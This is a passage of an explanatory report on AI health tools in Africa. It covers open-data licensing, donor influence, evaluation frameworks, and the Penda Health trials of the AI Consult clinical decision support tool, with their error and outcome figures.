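Some new licences are meant to keep data open while returning benefits to the region. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets different terms for users outside Africa and other developing countries, and can require them to share benefits. The Esethu licence puts licensing income into new data and local jobs. Marivate and colleagues chose CC BY for its openness, but wrote that standard licences often fail to protect local control and pointed to these two as better models.

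Neither has been proven on a large scale. In Marivate and colleagues' comparison, the Esethu corpus has nine hours of speech, while their own has 3,000. The terms would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely tell what a company used to train a closed model. A firm might also avoid them by paying people to make new recordings. Still, giving African developers free use and charging large foreign companies would be fair for data that a company cannot easily replace. The case for letting everyone use the data is stronger for the basic vocabulary of HIV or childbirth, where a missed word could harm a patient.

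### Who sets the agenda

Another worry is that foreign money decides what Africans build. In AlphaGalileo's *US$200bn Gates pledge ‘must drive self-reliance’*, an expert, Kyabayinze, said the goal "must be African-built AI, governed locally". The 2023 call partly met this goal by letting applicants choose the problem, but the foundation still chose the winners. Money for African languages does not always stay in Africa. Microsoft lists a university in the United Arab Emirates among the recipients of LINGUA Africa, a set of awards it worked on with the foundation, Google.org and the African research network Masakhane.

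Government-led programmes are the best response so far. Rwanda had spent more than 15 years on digital systems before Horizon1000 and has its own priorities. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said in Davos that about 70% of the cases its community health workers see are malaria. She wants AI tools trained on Rwandan data to improve diagnosis and predict outbreaks. Rwanda was also talking to Anthropic, which should make it less dependent on OpenAI.

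The Gates Foundation gave $4.6 million over 35 months for a national platform in Nigeria to expand the use of AI in health, farming and education, according to its *Pan-Atlantic University Foundation* (2025). The host is in Lagos, and many of the decisions are presumably made there, but the grant comes from an American foundation.

Foreign money can also disappear. The American aid agency USAID was one of the donors behind the Paris pledge until the US government suddenly dismantled the agency. Omino wants African governments and investors to pay for language technology themselves. Samuel Rutunda of Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company that collects speech data, told the same panel that this is difficult because government is "run by accountants" who want facts about what a technology will do. Language technology is so new that few such facts exist, he said.

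## Health workers, errors and proof of benefit

The effect of an AI health tool depends largely on what health workers do with its advice, and Brey has described one arrangement in some detail.

### A heart tracing and a referral

Brey gave Exemplars News a second version of the cardiology example, in which a "plain old GP" (general practitioner) records the electrical activity of a patient's heart. The tool suggests "with 90% accuracy" that the patient has a left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the left side of the heart, and that the tracing shows a change that can indicate a heart attack. The GP then refers the patient to a cardiologist.

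Whether this saves the cardiologist time depends on what 90% means. If nine out of ten of the tool's suggestions are right, few patients will make a wasted journey. But suppose the tool detects 90% of people with a condition and clears 90% of those without it, and that 10 out of 1,000 patients have it. The tool finds 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm for 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 108 patients referred to the cardiologist have the condition. A GP who used the tool only on patients with chest pain or breathlessness would refer far fewer people without the condition, so the GP's judgement still matters a lot.

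At the New Delhi roundtable on 20 February 2026, Brey closed by saying that "we need to keep humans at the center of the AI revolution". The Digital Watch transcript is garbled and lacks the start of the talk, and in the surviving text Brey does not say how much control those humans should have. Two trained people consider the tool's suggestion in the cardiology example, while one inexperienced doctor is the only check in Brey's example of the baby in rural Sudan.

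### Four levels of evaluation

The surviving part of the talk begins in the middle of an account of four levels of evaluation. They closely match a framework from the Agency Fund, a non-profit funder, which developed it with the Center for Global Development and J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials. Brey's employer supports a handbook based on it, according to IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice*. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* gives a question for each level, and an HIV chatbot can serve as an example:

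1. **Model:** Does the AI model produce the desired responses? Developers could check its answers to a set of test questions.
2. **Product:** Does the product lead to meaningful interactions? They could see whether girls can open the chatbot on a cheap phone and keep using it.
3. **User:** Does it improve what users think, feel and do? More of them might go for an HIV test.
4. **Impact:** Does access to it improve people's lives? Fewer might become infected.

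Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. In an Oxford-led randomised trial, people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

Brey's third level seems a little broader than the published one, since it covers how a tool fits into a clinic's work. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* argues for extending the framework in a similar way, by adding process evaluations, which examine how people deliver a programme in practice.

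Brey complained that funders had "got caught up with investment at levels one and two". Some of that spending is sensible, because an impact trial of an unfinished product wastes money. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders to match the evaluation to the product's stage and not to ask for proof of impact too early. Brey's complaint is fair where a tool is already in clinics but nobody has evaluated it at the later levels.

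### The button that clinicians ignored

Brey's example of a problem at the third level was a button marked "AI assist". Clinicians reached it only after they had made their notes, written the prescription and counselled the patient, and by then they did not want it. The developers moved the button earlier in the consultation, when help made sense to the user, "and the results changed". In the transcript, Brey does not name the clinic or say how much the results changed.

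Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had a similar experience. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In February 2024 Penda gave these officers a button that requested an LLM's comments on a visit, but they used it in only about 60% of visits, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

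Penda replaced the button with software that checks the notes automatically as the clinician finishes each part. This version, AI Consult, shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell if it has advice the clinician may want to read. For a serious concern, it shows a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. That was too late, because the clinician had often explained the plan already and found it awkward to change.

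Even with better timing, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved in the first month as colleagues who could not. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. After these changes, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians without the tool. Much of this work was training and management, which supports Brey's view that a good model and a good product are only part of the job.

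### Verified AI and the zero-error standard

Brey then asked the audience whether they would board a flight with a 95% chance of arriving safely, and pointed out that even at 99%, one in every hundred flights leaving Delhi would crash. Brey said the standard in health care should be "0% risk of failure".

Brey calls AI that meets this bar "verified AI". It would document its inputs and show the logic that led to the output, making the model a "glass box" instead of a "black box". Safeguards would make "100% sure" that it never prescribed a drug the patient was allergic to, caused a catastrophe or relied on fundamentally flawed logic. Brey was inviting partners to work towards this, not presenting a finished product.

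As the analogy shows, a small error rate adds up. Suppose that 1,000 clinics, the number Horizon1000 aims to reach, each see 50 patients a day, and that a tool gives wrong advice for 1% of patients. That makes 500 errors a day. But if clinicians without the tool make a mistake with 20% of patients, they make 10,000 errors a day. Errors would then fall by 95% if every clinician followed the tool, yet the tool would still fail Brey's test.

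These numbers are assumed. No clinician has an error rate close to 0%, and even 20% may be too low. Korom and colleagues' results imply that doctors reviewing the notes found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without AI and a treatment error in about 57%.

The severity of errors matters as well as their number, because 500 dangerous errors could do more harm than 10,000 trivial ones. A software fault can also recur in every clinic until somebody fixes it, while a clinician's bad habit affects only that clinician's patients. This is a good reason to hold software to a higher standard than a person, but not to demand perfection.

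No test could show that a tool's error rate is 0%. If testers check *n* cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Penda's staff found nothing unsafe in the 99 visits they could assess in an early audit, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Showing that catastrophic errors occur less than once in a million consultations would take about three million consultations without one.

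Waiting for a better tool also harms patients. A baby in respiratory distress can't put off care the way an airline passenger can put off a flight. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year if all of Penda's clinicians used it. If they are right, each year spent perfecting the tool before using it would let those errors happen, and Penda is only one small chain of clinics.

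Even a perfect record might not win people's trust. Prokar Dasgupta, a surgeon on the same panel, described a robot that had removed pigs' gallbladders with 100% accuracy. When Dasgupta asked an audience who would let it operate on them, one person raised a hand.

### What a glass box can show

Recording all of a model's inputs and outputs is easy and helps investigators after an accident, but showing why the model gave its answer is much harder. An LLM produces text through calculations with billions of numbers, and its explanation is more text produced in the same way. The explanation can be sensible, and even medically correct, without describing what led to the answer.

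AI Consult gives a written reason with each alert, which is still useful because a clinician can check it against the patient's condition. If it recommends a drug because of a fever the patient doesn't have, the clinician can reject the advice without knowing how the model works.

Brey's standard makes the most sense for a short list of catastrophic errors. A simple program, separate from the LLM, can check each prescription against the patient's recorded allergies, weight and pregnancy status, and block any that breaks a rule. Engineers can test this program far more thoroughly than an LLM because it always gives the same result for the same input. At another session in New Delhi that day, the Indian company EkaCare demonstrated a system that replaced amoxicillin with clindamycin because of a patient's allergy, according to Digital Watch's *Transforming Health Systems with AI From Lab to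 Last Mile* (2026).

Penda's records include an error that a check of this kind might have prevented. A clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer one. Before it had an LLM, Penda used fixed rules for some common conditions. These rules, together with other improvements, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the rules covered too few of the situations clinicians face.

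Even a perfect allergy check fails if nobody has recorded the allergy. Fixed rules also do little about bias. If a model misses tuberculosis because its training data came from rich countries, it breaks no prescribing rule, but the patient goes home untreated. The zero-error standard is therefore hard to reconcile with Brey's remark that bias should not slow development, unless the remark applies only to building tools, not to using them on patients.

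### What human reviewers miss

Keeping a person in charge protects patients only if that person responds well to the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this during a randomised trial at Penda, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that AI Consult gave with red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so the tool fails a zero-error standard.

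The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Only 82 pieces of advice fell below "mostly safe", so at least 634 of the unjustified responses involved sound advice. In these clinics, failing to act on good advice seems to have been a much bigger problem than trusting bad advice.

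Early in the 2025 study, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. The alerts did not appear reliably at that stage, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

Clinicians may come to trust the tools too much as they improve, because someone who has seen a hundred correct suggestions has little reason to check the next one. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI could also erode clinicians' skills. The 2025 study found no sign of this over its ten weeks. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they were learning from it.

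### Better decisions, but no proof of better health

Penda's two studies provide the best evidence on Brey's third and fourth levels. In the first, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of its clinicians to receive AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of visits. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped write it.

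The trial by Agweyu and colleagues came next and ran from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and persistent symptoms. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

The table separates clinicians' decisions from patients' health. The first two rows are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues reported.

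| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error (2025 study) | about 35% | about 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error (2025 study) | about 57% | about 49% |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days (2025 study) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (trial) | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Decisions improved by a statistically significant amount, but there was no statistically significant difference in health. In the trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits also gave higher ratings to diagnoses and treatment plans when clinicians had the tool.

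Even the findings about clinicians' decisions call for some caution. In the 2025 study, two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which may make the same care look better to a reviewer. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

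In the trial, treatment failed slightly more often with AI, yet Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease. That figure comes from an analysis that adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, because the two groups were spread unevenly across them. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have helped a little or not at all, and a large benefit is unlikely.

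Clinicians could easily make better decisions without changing these figures. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does. An unnecessary antibiotic is an error, but it seldom makes the patient feel worse. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had wanted the drugs. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's investigators, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, 14 times as many as the trial had.

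Average results can also hide a large benefit to a few patients. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, thought that a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The case closely resembles Brey's cardiology example, though Njeri used a stethoscope. She found only about half of the tool's recommendations helpful.

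The model cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The 4 cents excludes computers, internet access and the coaching that Penda needed in 2025. Consultations took about three minutes longer with AI in the 2025 study, which would matter in a crowded clinic, but the median in the trial was 11 minutes with or without AI.

Penda is also an unusual place to test a tool for low-resource settings, because it is a private, urban chain with electronic records, regular audits and on-site laboratories. A rural clinic with weaker care has more errors to prevent, but it may lack the internet connection, typed notes and managers that made AI Consult work. Newer models are stronger than GPT-4o, but a stronger model would not help when clinicians ignore sound advice.

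### The Evidence for AI in Health fund

Of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023, only four took place in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). On the day of Brey's talk, the foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation announced Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), a $60 million fund to produce more evidence. The money is for three years, and all findings will be free to read, according to Wellcome's *EVAH*.

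The first call covered tools that help frontline workers with tasks such as diagnosis and referral in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP* (2026) offered teams grants of up to $1 million to study how an early tool works in practice, including its safety and its fit with clinic routines, or up to $3 million to measure a mature tool's effect on health. These grants correspond roughly to Brey's third and fourth levels, so the fund partly answers the complaint about where the money goes.

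A $3 million grant would provide about $22 per patient for a trial of 139,000 people, which is little for recruiting patients and following them up. Narrower questions would be cheaper to answer. Brey gave two such examples in New Delhi, asking whether AI improves the diagnosis of tuberculosis and whether it helps people with diabetes keep to their treatment. Researchers can measure either effect in a much smaller group, because missed cases and missed doses are far more common than treatment failures at Penda.

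Proposals were due on 1 April 2026, and J-PAL expected to send the first notices in June, with final awards subject to further checks by the funders. No awards or results seem to have been published by early December. The larger projects last 12 to 24 months, according to CSDE, a population research centre at the University of Washington. Their findings on patients' health are therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.
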